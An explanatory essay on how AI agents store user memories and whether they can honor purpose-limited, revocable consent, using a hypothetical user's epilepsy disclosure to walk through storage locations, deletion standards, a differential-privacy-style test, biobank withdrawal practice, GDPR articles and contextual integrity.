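# Can AI agents honor revocable, purpose-limited consent over what they remember?

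## What an AI agent remembers, and what consent to it means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching the web, filling in forms, sending email or booking appointments. Many agents, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now keep information about their users and use it in later conversations. This saves people from explaining the same allergy or project every week. But people usually tell an assistant something for a particular purpose, and the assistant could later use it for others. People also change their minds about what they want an assistant to keep. Whether an agent can use a fact for one purpose only, and delete it on request, depends first on where the fact is stored.

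A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change through conversation alone. The model produces each answer from its weights and its context, which is the text it is given at that moment: standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched. So if an assistant can use on Tuesday what someone mentioned on Monday, software outside the model stored it and put it back into the context on Tuesday. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside the model and can use in later sessions. The operator is whoever runs the agent and controls that storage, usually a company. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes such memories as typically separate inferences about the user, which the agent keeps in ordinary language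 and uses as context for later requests.

### Where one sentence goes

A hypothetical user, Ana, tells her assistant that she has epilepsy so that it can book medical appointments for her. Some months later, she withdraws her consent. By then, the information may have spread far beyond that conversation.

It starts in the current context, and the model's reply joins it there: "I'll look for a neurologist who treats epilepsy." Ana did not write the reply, but it contains the same fact. The reply is derived memory, which is anything the system produced from an earlier record, whether a reply, a summary or a profile entry. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares memory in brains and in agents, calls the context "working memory" and explains that it mainly takes the form of a key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for text it has already processed.

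The operator normally saves the whole conversation as chat history, and the model can draw on old chats even if Ana never reopens them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can search a paying user's past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a request and adds them to the context the model reads.

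Searching stored text by meaning usually requires an index of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If Ana later asks which sports are safe for her, the search can match her question to the epilepsy sentence even though the two share almost no words. *MemSifter* (2026), a paper on memory retrieval, names text chunks and embeddings as the typical units of an external store. The model usually doesn't read the embeddings. The index only determines which stored text the model receives, so it is easy to overlook when someone asks where the information about the epilepsy is stored.

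Saved facts are short entries that the assistant writes about a user, on request or on its own. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that the first version in ChatGPT, from April 2024, wrote them only during the conversation and needed a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Claude now saves entries by topic during the chat. Whether Ana's diagnosis is saved depends on which assistant she uses. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude does not save health topics unless the user switches them on, and that it then shows a notice each time it saves one. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* likewise warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers. Anthropic's default is the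 most cautious of these, but it covers only memory entries. The chat in which Ana mentioned epilepsy stays in her history, where Claude can find it if chat search is on.

Summaries are harder to trace to a single remark. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that builds a description of the user from many conversations. A more capable version followed in 2026. It updates the description over time, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one after the date has gone by. Ana might find a line such as "teaches at a primary school, manages epilepsy, prefers morning appointments", built from three chats weeks apart. She can read and correct a summary page, though OpenAI cautions that the page may leave out details that the assistant can still use.

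The agent then adds "Neurology, epilepsy review" to Ana's calendar and emails a clinic to ask for a slot. The calendar is a connected app, a service that Ana has allowed the agent to read from or write to, and its contents return to the model whenever the agent checks her week. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to AI systems. The clinic, however, now has its own copy of the email. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, classes messages, payments and similar results as external commitments, which are effects that the agent no longer fully owns but that should remain traceable to the stored information behind them.

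The operator may also train future models on Ana's chats. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google trains its models on saved Gemini chats while its "Keep Activity" setting is on. In either case, Ana's sentence could enter a training set, which is an ordinary file, and then leave some trace in the weights of a later model.

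| Place | What Ana's sentence becomes there | Who writes it | How it reaches the model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The sentence itself and the model's reply | Ana and the model | Directly, while the conversation lasts |
| Chat history | The saved conversation | The operator's software | Ana reopens the chat, or a search finds it |
| Saved facts | "Has epilepsy" | The assistant, on request or on its own | The software adds the entry to the context |
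| Summary | One line in a profile drawn from many chats | A model, in the background or after a chat | The software adds the relevant part to the context |
| Search index | An embedding of the sentence | The operator's software | Indirectly: it selects the text that the model reads |
| Connected app | Calendar event: "Neurology, epilepsy review" | The agent, in another service's storage | The agent reads the calendar |
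| Outside recipient | Email to the clinic | The agent | Only if the clinic replies or the agent rereads the sent message |
| Training set and weights | One example among very many, then small changes to the weights | The operator, if it trains on chats | Through the weights, with no lookup, possibly for any user |

Operators hold further copies that do not ordinarily feed the assistant's answers, such as safety logs and chats picked out for human review.

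### Stored memory and weights

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of the field, separates nonparametric memory, which is stored outside the model, from parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights, also called parameters. The practical difference for Ana is that the operator can find an entry in an external store, show it to her, correct it or delete it, and can record which conversation it came from. *AI Meets Brain* lists efficient updating and precise tracking of sources among the advantages of external storage.

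Training a model on Ana's chat changes many of its weights by tiny amounts, and other people's texts change the same weights, so the weights contain no separate entry for Ana. A sentence that appeared only once in training may leave nothing recoverable, but if it does leave something, there is no index for finding it. Methods for removing the influence of such data after training are called machine unlearning.

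The boundary is less clear in some research systems. *MemDefrag* (2026) deals with latent memory, which consists of a model's internal states rather than readable text or weights. Some experimental designs keep these states long term. *MemSifter* leaves the user's raw text in an outside store but trains a separate model to search it. That model's weights are meant to hold the skill of picking out relevant records, not the facts themselves. Still, the memory that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe to their users is mostly text, which is easier to remove if a user withdraws consent.

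### Consent, purpose limitation and withdrawal

To consent is to agree to something one understands and could have refused. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, an organization that relies on a person's consent must be able to show that the person gave it. The law, as reprinted by the University of Minho, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Leaving a setting untouched fits that definition poorly. Google names consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature in Europe, yet the feature is on by default there, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Memory can be on by default and still rest on consent only if Google obtains agreement in some other way, such as on a screen that introduces the feature.

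Remembering that someone has epilepsy requires more, because health information is special category data under European and British law. An organization needs an additional justification to process it, and explicit consent is one. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), argues in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents may find explicit consent hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, such as a service that works properly without the sensitive data.

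Purpose limitation is the rule that information given for one purpose must not be used for an incompatible one. The GDPR, as quoted by the Carter Center, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It treats some further uses, such as scientific research and statistics, as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Few people would object if Ana's assistant reminded her to bring her medication list to the neurologist, but most would object if it mentioned her epilepsy while comparing life insurance quotes. Many cases fall in between, such as a warning about strobe lights when she buys concert tickets.

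New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives an example of the drift. A user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, during an application for disability accommodations, the agent brings up the earlier request unprompted and uses it to recommend insurance coverage. New America concludes that purposes are nearly impossible to define in advance because agents recombine data on the fly to meet whatever the user wants. That is too strong for a request like Ana's, since "booking medical appointments" is easy to write down. The conclusion is more convincing for an assistant whose only stated purpose is to be helpful. The ICO sees a related danger that organizations will set purposes so broadly that everything fits.

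To withdraw, or revoke, consent is to end a consent given earlier. The GDPR allows this at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* states that processing done before the withdrawal stays lawful. So the assistant did nothing wrong when it emailed the clinic in March, even if Ana withdraws her consent in June. It is less obvious what should happen in June to the calendar event, the summary line and the rest. That depends on whether withdrawal means the assistant must stop using the information, delete it, or behave as if Ana had never shared it.

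Consent is also only one of the grounds on which a company may process data. For users in the EU and the UK, Google relies on consent for Memory, on its contract with the user for answering requests, and on its own "legitimate interests" for improving its models with chats. If Ana withdrew her consent, that would therefore affect only Memory. To oppose the use of her chats for training, she would have to use a different right, the right to object, or change a setting. She is unlikely to make these distinctions. She gave permission in the everyday sense and expects to be able to end it, and a well-built agent would have to honor consent in this wider sense.

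### Storing, using, sharing and training

Ana's consent can cover four things: the operator storing the fact, the agent using it in its answers and actions, the agent sharing it with others, and the operator training models on it. A person can sensibly agree to some of these and refuse the rest. Ana would presumably accept storage, use for medical bookings and a message to the clinic, but she might be surprised that her consent could also cover training.

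Existing controls already pull the four apart, though unevenly:

- *Storing without using.* A Claude user can pause memory, which leaves the existing entries in place while Claude neither uses them nor adds new ones. ChatGPT offers "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a fact and leaves its source where it was.
- *Using without training.* A ChatGPT user can switch off model improvement and keep memory on.
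- *Sharing.* Google lets users choose which of their apps Gemini may draw on for personalization, with every connection off at first, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. That governs what comes in. In the other direction, Gemini passes on whatever information a task needs, and the services that receive it follow their own privacy policies.

Most of these switches apply to a whole feature, app or chat, and none can express a permission as narrow as "epilepsy, for medical appointments only." Some controls come closer. For example, Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and a user can cut a project off from the general memory, so Ana could run all her medical errands inside one project. The boundary would still depend on which project she was using, so she would have to remember to work in the right one.

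An agent has to store permissions as well as the information they cover. Ding and colleagues count permissions and consents as part of an agent's lasting state, alongside facts and preferences, and they distinguish having a record from having the authority to act on it. They give the example of a user who states a preference and later retracts it. An agent built and scored for following stated preferences may keep following the retracted one, because the scoring gives it no credit for noticing that its authority has lapsed.

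### The question for each place

Three questions apply to each place in the table. Can Ana's permission be limited to medical appointments there, and later ended? What would have to be spent or given up to do that? How would anyone know it had been done?

Honoring this kind of consent requires storage, computing and engineering from the operator, and it also burdens the user. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that asks after every prompt what it may keep, for how long and for what purposes. They expect people to tire of the questions and either drop the agent or agree to everything. They also imagine someone who told an agent months ago to forget a peanut allergy, then asks it to order lunch and gets a spring roll with peanut sauce. Ana runs a similar risk if her assistant plans a trip that leaves her without sleep before a long drive.

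Ana sees so little of the system that she can't easily tell whether the operator honored her withdrawal of consent. ChatGPT can list sources below a personalized answer, but OpenAI notes that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. If the assistant never mentions epilepsy again after she withdraws consent, she can't tell whether the operator deleted every record or kept them all and instructed the assistant not to bring them up.

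## Deciding what a withdrawal of consent must undo

Before an operator can honor Ana's withdrawal, it has to decide how much to undo. It could stop using the fact, delete the record of it, delete whatever the system made from that record, or make the agent behave as if Ana had never mentioned epilepsy. Each standard is stricter than the one before.

### Four standards

The mildest standard is to stop future use. The operator keeps everything it has, but the agent no longer draws on Ana's epilepsy when it answers her or acts for her. Pausing a memory feature works roughly this way. Ana can change her mind later and lose nothing, but her diagnosis stays in storage, where a security breach or software fault could expose it. Future use is also harder to define than it looks. If Ana has a neurology appointment next Tuesday, the agent would normally remind her on Monday. She almost certainly still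 wants that reminder, even though it uses her epilepsy, or at least something that followed from it.

It is easy to delete the wrong record. The memory page shows Ana the saved fact "Has epilepsy", which the assistant copied from a message in her chat history. Ding and colleagues note that deletion in ChatGPT works separately for memory, chat history, files and connected apps. Ana could therefore delete the saved fact and leave the original message behind. Deleting only the message may not remove the information either. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), which studies what agents retain while they are running, found that deleting the stored record made no difference to what leaked, because the information survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache.

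The third standard therefore also covers derived memory, such as the summary line, the embedding and the agent's own replies. Some of these records mix the epilepsy with other facts. The line "teaches at a primary school, manages epilepsy, prefers morning appointments" needs rewriting, since deleting it would lose two facts that Ana never asked the assistant to forget. Other derived records don't mention epilepsy. Suppose the agent, knowing the diagnosis, wrote itself a rule to avoid overnight flights for Ana. A search for "epilepsy" won't find it. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Of the 435 entries in Ding and colleagues' survey, 112 touch on recoverability, but almost all of those are about removing data from weights, and very few follow a deletion through an agent's memory.

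The counterfactual standard requires the agent to behave as if Ana had never told it about her epilepsy. This covers the rule about flights, even if nobody can find it, and any guesses the agent might make from a pharmacy order or a string of neurology appointments. The standard also forbids deleting too much. One method in *Forgetting Without Restarting* left no trace of the target text, but it also removed material that an agent never exposed to that text would have had. Ana's assistant would fail in the same way if it forgot her home address along with her epilepsy.

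| What exists | Stop future use | Delete the record | Delete what was derived | Counterfactual standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's message | Keep, but don't use | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Saved fact, "Has epilepsy" | Keep, but don't use | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Summary line | Keep, but ignore the epilepsy | Keep | Rewrite without the epilepsy | Rewrite as if Ana had never mentioned it |
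| Rule against overnight flights | Keep, but don't use | Keep, and go on using | Delete, if the operator can trace it | Must not affect later trips |
| Guess from other records | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible | No likelier than from an agent never told |

### The counterfactual standard as a formula

Imagine two agents. One learned of Ana's epilepsy, used it and then deleted it. The other is identical except that Ana never told it. Both now receive the same requests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so neither agent does the same thing every time, and the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let E be any set of behaviors, such as "all replies that mention seizures" or "all travel plans without an overnight flight". The standard requires that, for every E,

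Pr[agent after deletion in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[agent never told in E] + δ

and that the same holds with the two agents exchanged. Here e is the constant 2.718. The form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical definition that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in the data.

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference beyond that ratio. If both are 0, the agents must behave identically. Leaving δ aside, one agent may do something up to about 1.1 times as often as the other at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1, and about 148 times at ε = 5, which is hardly a restriction.

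Suppose an agent that knows nothing about Ana's health would warn her about strobe lights in 1% of conversations about concert tickets. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the agent may warn her in at most about 1.2% of them after deletion. If it warns her in 30%, some information about her health has survived the deletion.

The exchanged inequality catches the opposite failure. Ana, who teaches at a primary school, might ask what to do if a pupil has a seizure. An agent never told about her epilepsy would answer in, say, 99% of cases, so the agent after deletion must answer in at least about 89%. An agent that has kept the diagnosis along with an instruction to avoid the subject might refuse, and the refusal would hint at the diagnosis. Instructions such as "don't mention this again" are therefore a poor way to meet the fourth standard, even when the model follows them perfectly.

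For very specific facts, ε hardly matters. Suppose Ana had also told the agent the exact dose of her medication. An agent that was never told the dose would have almost no chance of stating it unprompted. Multiplying a probability near zero by e^ε still gives a number near zero, so δ is in effect the permitted chance of leaking the dose. Whether 0.001 is small enough depends on what counts as one behavior. If the limit applies to each reply separately, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak could reach 86% over 2,000 replies. The limit protects Ana much better if it covers everything the agent does from the deletion onward.

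No test can try every E. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares an agent after deletion with a matched agent that never saw the secret, but it can measure the difference only for the behaviors it samples.

The formula also leaves open whether the second agent, which was never told about Ana's epilepsy, receives messages that resulted from her telling the assistant. The clinic sends reminders headed "epilepsy review" only because the assistant emailed it after Ana mentioned her epilepsy. If the second agent receives those reminders anyway, it soon learns the diagnosis, and the agent after deletion may learn it again too. If it doesn't receive them, the agent after deletion has to ignore messages in Ana's inbox. The first reading seems more workable, since an operator can't unsend an email, but it might make Ana's withdrawal effective only until the clinic next writes to her.

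The formula constrains only the agent's behavior, so an operator could move Ana's message to an archive the agent can't reach and still satisfy every inequality. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, one method suppressed the leaks while the information stayed in the agent's state. An operator that wants to meet the counterfactual standard honestly therefore has to delete the records as well.

### Permission and benefit

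How much Ana is entitled to ask for depends partly on what consent is. On one view, it is a permission, and ending it changes only what others may do from then on. If Ana lets a neighbor park in her driveway and later changes her mind, the neighbor must move the car but did nothing wrong in the months before. The same reasoning applies to the assistant's email to the clinic. A practical argument also supports this view, since few people would act on a permission that the giver could cancel retroactively.

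The permission view supports more than the first standard, because storing something is also conduct. The neighbor can't leave the car in the driveway just because it arrived with permission. Similarly, if the operator still holds Ana's message, the summary line or the rule about flights in July, it is doing something she no longer allows. The only effects the view doesn't cover are those that no longer involve holding or consulting anything about her, such as an appointment she has already attended.

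On a rival view, anyone who still benefits from information is still using it. Suppose the operator deletes every record about Ana but has already trained a model on her chats and many other people's. On this view, the operator is still using her information because it earns money from what the model learned. The view also fits Ana's likely complaint that deleting the word "epilepsy" does her little good if the assistant keeps steering her away from overnight flights.

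But benefits have no natural end. The clinic gained a patient, Ana found a good doctor and the operator kept a satisfied customer. If all of that counts as continued use, no withdrawal could be complete. A narrower version is more convincing. It counts only the ways the agent's treatment of Ana still depends on her having epilepsy, which includes the rule about flights but not the operator's past income. This version leads to the counterfactual standard for how the agent treats Ana, but it doesn't settle what the operator owes her for a tiny improvement in a model that serves everyone.

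If Ana tells a human friend about her diagnosis and later asks the friend to drop the subject, the friend can stop mentioning it and refuse to pass it on, but can't choose to forget it. If the friend then quietly picks a film without flashing lights, hardly anyone would call that a breach of trust. The permission view fits this case easily because it only governs conduct. The benefit view requires something the friend can't do, and it makes little sense to blame people for that.

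That seems to count against the stricter standards, but perhaps people settle for silence from their friends only because they can't get more. They expect more when someone holds the information outside their own head. When a couple separates and one partner asks the other to delete intimate photographs, a promise never to look at them again isn't enough, and "I'd remember them anyway" is no excuse for keeping the files. An agent's external memory is much more like the photographs than like the friend's mind. The operator might argue that it can't remove information from a model's weights, but it can't argue that about a database.

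If Ana had a seizure, though, the friend could tell the ambulance crew about her diagnosis, and an agent that met the fourth standard could not. This is a reason to let Ana choose how far her withdrawal goes, but a weak reason for the operator to choose the mildest standard for her.

### How medical research handles withdrawal

Medical research has faced the same problem for decades, most awkwardly in biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for many future studies. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces how the right to withdraw grew. The Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, let people end an experiment only if continuing seemed impossible to them. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, lets them leave at any time without reprisal. In 2003 UNESCO's declaration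 on genetic data added that researchers should handle a withdrawing person's data and samples as that person wishes. The paper quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm, who describes this later right as "unconditional" and needing no justification.

The right to withdraw then narrowed slightly. Guidelines for epidemiology in 2009 required researchers to stop collecting new data about someone who withdrew, but let them keep the data they already had if they had made this clear from the start. Melham and colleagues suggest that the right may have passed its peak.

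Part of the explanation is that the risk has changed. Biobank research on stored samples poses no risk of "direct physical harm" (Eriksson and Helgesson, quoted by Melham and colleagues), and the main danger is that private information gets out. How much this weakens the right to withdraw depends on what the right was for. Schaefer and Wertheimer defend it as protection for people who know less than the researchers, can't hedge against an uncertain outcome and may face an unwelcome intrusion on their bodies. They also argue that it helps maintain public trust. Apart from the bodily intrusion, all of this applies to Ana, who knew far less than the operator about where her sentence would go.

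UK Biobank offers graded withdrawal, with three levels:

- *No further contact.* The biobank stops writing to the participant but keeps using the samples and data, and keeps collecting new information from medical records.
- *No further access.* It also stops collecting from medical records, but goes on using what it has.
- *No further use.* It also stops giving the data and samples to researchers, and destroys the samples.

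Ana could have similar options. She might want the assistant to stop mentioning her epilepsy, stop reading new messages from the clinic, or erase what it already has. Melham and colleagues favor this kind of choice over all-or-nothing withdrawal. They also want people to be able to resume an earlier level of participation, perhaps through dynamic consent, an interface for making specific choices and changing them later. Several research projects have since tried dynamic consent.

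Even the strictest level of withdrawal has limits. UK Biobank warns that it may not be able to trace every leftover sample it has sent out, that it keeps some information for audit, and that it can't remove data from analyses already done. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes the data and destroys the material but lets ongoing projects keep their de-identified share. LifeGene in Sweden keeps a minimal record, outside the database that researchers use, so that it doesn't contact the person again.

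LifeGene's minimal record would suit an AI agent well. If Ana mentions her epilepsy again in passing, the agent should probably not save it, which requires a record that she withdrew consent. A note reading "do not store epilepsy" would reveal the fact it is meant to protect, but the operator could keep the note where the model can't read it and have separate software check new entries against it. This is a small, deliberate departure from the counterfactual standard, because an agent that Ana had never told about her epilepsy would have no such note.

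Biobanks don't recall finished results, for several reasons. Once researchers have combined thousands of people's data in a summary, they may not be able to isolate one person's contribution. Other scientists need an archive to check published findings. HUNT also argues that its partners need to know that a project, once begun, can finish. These reasons apply only partly to Ana's case. Nobody needs her summary line to check a scientific result, and the operator can find it in a well-kept store. Trained weights are closer to the combined data, since her contribution may be hard to isolate. The clinic's claim is rather like that of HUNT's partners, because it set aside an appointment in good faith. The appointment Ana attended resembles a finished analysis, but her summary line is more like a frozen sample, because the agent will use it again.

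Participants disagree about the right to withdraw. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, 62.6% of patients wanted to be able to withdraw at any time. The same paper cites 71.2% support in a study from Alberta, but only 28.8% among 600 Egyptian patients asked about withdrawing their blood samples. The questions weren't the same in every survey, and donating blood for research is very different from chatting with an assistant. Still, the results don't suggest that everyone wants the strictest standard, which is another argument for offering a choice.

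### What European law requires

Article 7(3) of the GDPR (European Union, 2016) follows the permission view of the past. Withdrawing consent leaves earlier processing lawful, and organizations must tell people this before they consent. The article also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, which is demanding for assistants. Ana may have agreed with one tap, and withdrawing hardly seems as easy if she has to search through saved memories, chats, files and connected apps.

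Under Article 17, if someone withdraws consent and the organization has no other legal ground for processing the data it still holds, it must erase that data "without undue delay". For ordinary information that condition could be a large loophole, because companies often also rely on a contract or on their legitimate interests. But Article 9 allows anyone to process health data only under ten exceptions, and neither a contract with the user nor the company's legitimate interests is among them. Once Ana withdraws her explicit consent, an ordinary assistant therefore has few other grounds for keeping her diagnosis. The clinic doesn't have to erase her file when she withdraws consent from the assistant, since one exception covers health care by professionals who are bound to secrecy.

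Despite the duty to erase, an organization may keep data as far as it needs them for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair. It normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. It must also tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

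None of this mentions the four standards, but on a plain reading, the law requires roughly the third. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which covers both the summary line and a rule in Ana's profile about her flights. When the duty to erase applies, stopping use isn't enough. Article 18 provides for keeping data without otherwise using them, but only in particular situations, such as when the person needs the data for a legal claim. The counterfactual standard goes beyond Article 17, which requires erasing data but doesn't address how a system behaves afterward.

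The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, had not altered any of these rules by late 2026. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as plans on 17 November.

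The proposals also leave Articles 7 and 17 themselves unchanged. Neither article appears among the amendments in the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), or in *Omnibus Table GDPR* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi's review of the Commission's original text.

A proposed change to Article 9 could matter more to someone like Ana. Under the May draft, a developer that finds stray health data in a training set or a model would have to erase it. If erasure were impossible or took "manifestly disproportionate effort", the developer could instead stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching anyone else. Developers would often be able to suppress data in model weights this way rather than erase it. EDRi wants a stricter test that would let developers keep such data only if removing it were technically impossible. The draft's explanatory text adds that the exception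 should not cover health data collected through prompts. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported this limit. Ana typed her diagnosis into a prompt, so if this limit survives the negotiations, an operator that trained a model on her chat could not use the exception to keep that data.

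## Defining the purposes for which a memory may be used

Ana allowed her assistant to use the fact that she has epilepsy for one purpose, booking medical appointments. This permission is harder to apply than it sounds. To find a neurologist, the assistant may have to type "epilepsy" into a search engine or a booking website, and the permission doesn't mention either. It also doesn't specify how much the assistant may tell the clinic, or whether a reminder to pack her tablets for a holiday counts as medical.

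### Information flows and their norms

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy which holds that gathering and passing on information should follow the norms of the context. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued for it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), drawing on Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own principles of justice. Under this theory, a patient can tell a doctor everything without losing privacy, because information ought to flow that way in medicine.

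Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow with five parameters. For the email that booked Ana's appointment, they are:

- *Sender:* the assistant, acting for a patient.
- *Recipient:* the clinic.
- *Subject:* Ana, as a patient.
- *Information type:* a diagnosis.
- *Transmission principle:* the conditions on the flow, here that Ana agreed and that the clinic keeps the information confidential.

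A change in any one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation. The same email would be wrong if it went to Ana's head teacher, or if the clinic were free to sell it. The theory also identifies people by their roles, so a neurologist who learns of the diagnosis at work may not bring it up at a neighbor's party.

The norms come from social contexts such as health care, education and family life, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Some norms are laws and others are unwritten habits. They differ between cultures and change over time. Researchers look for them in regulations, custom and what people expect. Nissenbaum points out that American privacy rules for health and financial data contain all five parameters. In two large survey experiments, people also paid attention to all five, and when a description left some out, they varied in how they interpreted it.

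Suppose Ana asks her assistant to compare health insurance, and it sends her diagnosis to a comparison website without asking her. To judge this new flow, an evaluator lists the five parameters and compares them with established practice. A human secretary who had booked Ana's appointments wouldn't volunteer her diagnosis to an insurer, so the assistant has broken a norm. That counts against the flow but doesn't rule it out, since some new practices are improvements. The evaluator then considers who gains and who loses. The insurer can price its risk better, while Ana may pay more or may find a policy that really covers her. The evaluator next considers wider values, such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context itself. Patients who fear where their information will go may lie to doctors or avoid them, which makes health care less effective. The same could happen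 with an assistant that people use to reach doctors. The website flow fails this test fairly clearly, especially because the assistant could have asked first.

Nissenbaum's theory favors established norms, and she concedes that critics may see those norms as whatever suits the powerful. For an assistant that remembers, the more pressing problem is that hardly any norms have had time to form. The theory lets an evaluator go straight to interests, values and purposes when there is no older practice to compare, but people are more likely to disagree about the result.

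### Consent as one condition among many

In this scheme, consent is only one transmission principle. Others include "with notice", "in confidence" and "required by law". Tax authorities learn people's incomes without asking permission, and American doctors must report certain diseases to health officials even if the patient objects. Neither flow violates privacy on Nissenbaum's account.

A flow of information can also be wrong when the person agreed to it. An employer might invite applicants to have their assistants export everything they remember about the applicants' health, and Ana might agree because she needs the job. If most applicants agree, refusing starts to look suspicious, and people with epilepsy are at a disadvantage whether they agree or refuse.

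Asking for consent more carefully wouldn't fix this. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, identifies a deeper flaw in notice and consent, which is that it assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum took the argument further in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014). Once enough people have disclosed a trait, a company can work out which easily observed facts go along with it and infer the trait in people who never agreed to anything, so one person's refusal protects very little.

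Ana's original permission is a stronger case for relying on consent than most, because she shared a single fact for a task she understood. But her consent isn't the only basis for sharing information about her, so withdrawing it ends only the information flows that depended on it. The clinic's file, for example, is based on the norms of medicine instead.

According to *the danger of contextual integrity*, American state privacy laws still mostly rely on notice and choice, even though Nissenbaum's contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science.

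### The legal test of compatible purposes

European law takes a different route to a similar place. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, a new use must be compatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) explains how to judge compatibility. As set out in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official title, the organization must consider, among other things:

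- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organization
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special categories such as health
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

An introductory note to the law, which DATUREX reproduces, adds that context includes what people can reasonably expect from that relationship. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* quotes the EU's Court of Justice as requiring a "sufficiently close link" between the purposes. Further use must also not depart from people's legitimate expectations.

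A reminder to bring a medication list to the neurologist passes easily. Sending the diagnosis to an insurance website does badly on almost every factor. A warning about strobe lights at a concert is harder to judge. It has little connection to medical appointments and uses sensitive data, but the consequences are mild and only Ana sees it. The article assigns no weights to its factors, so two careful lawyers could disagree.

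For Ana, though, the test may hardly apply. An organization doesn't need it if the person consents to the new purpose. If the original processing rested on consent, guidelines from the European project PANELFIT treat additional purposes as incompatible, apart from those the law approves in advance, because consent always covers specified purposes. The United Kingdom has a similar rule in its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. Article 8A, added by a 2025 act, generally requires fresh consent before data collected on the basis of consent can be used for a new purpose. The exceptions are narrow and don't include scientific research. The five factors still help show what Ana's original consent covered. The medication reminder is arguably part of arranging an appointment, so it may not be a new purpose.

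The two approaches differ most in who sets the purpose. Under the GDPR, the organization does, and a company could try to set one as broad as "personalizing your experience". In contextual integrity, the purposes come from the social context, such as health care or education, and a company can't redefine them in its privacy policy.

Purpose limitation handles internal use better than the five parameters do. If the assistant consults Ana's diagnosis while planning her holiday and tells only her, nothing reaches a new recipient, so the five parameters barely capture the use. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped formalize the theory, urged adding a sixth parameter for use, and describes being increasingly persuaded. The reason given is corporate takeovers, in which one company acquires data it could never have obtained through an ordinary transfer. Agent memory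 is an even better reason, since an agent does most of its work with a stored fact inside one system.

### Three wordings of Ana's permission

Ana could write her permission by topic, by task or as a full flow:

- *By topic:* "You may use my epilepsy whenever health is relevant."
- *By task:* "You may use my epilepsy to book medical appointments."
- *By full flow:* "You may tell a clinic I have chosen that I have epilepsy, in confidence, to arrange my appointment. Use it for nothing else."

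| Request | By topic | By task | By full flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a neurologist | Allows it, with no limit on who learns the diagnosis | Allows it, but a booking website could learn the diagnosis too | Allows the booking, but is too narrow for finding a clinic |
| Plan a holiday | Allows useful advice, but also lets the assistant tell the hotel | Too narrow: no reminder to pack medication | Too narrow in the same way |
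| Draft a job application | Too broad: one health question on the form could trigger disclosure | Rightly forbids it, unless Ana wants an adjustment | Same as by task |
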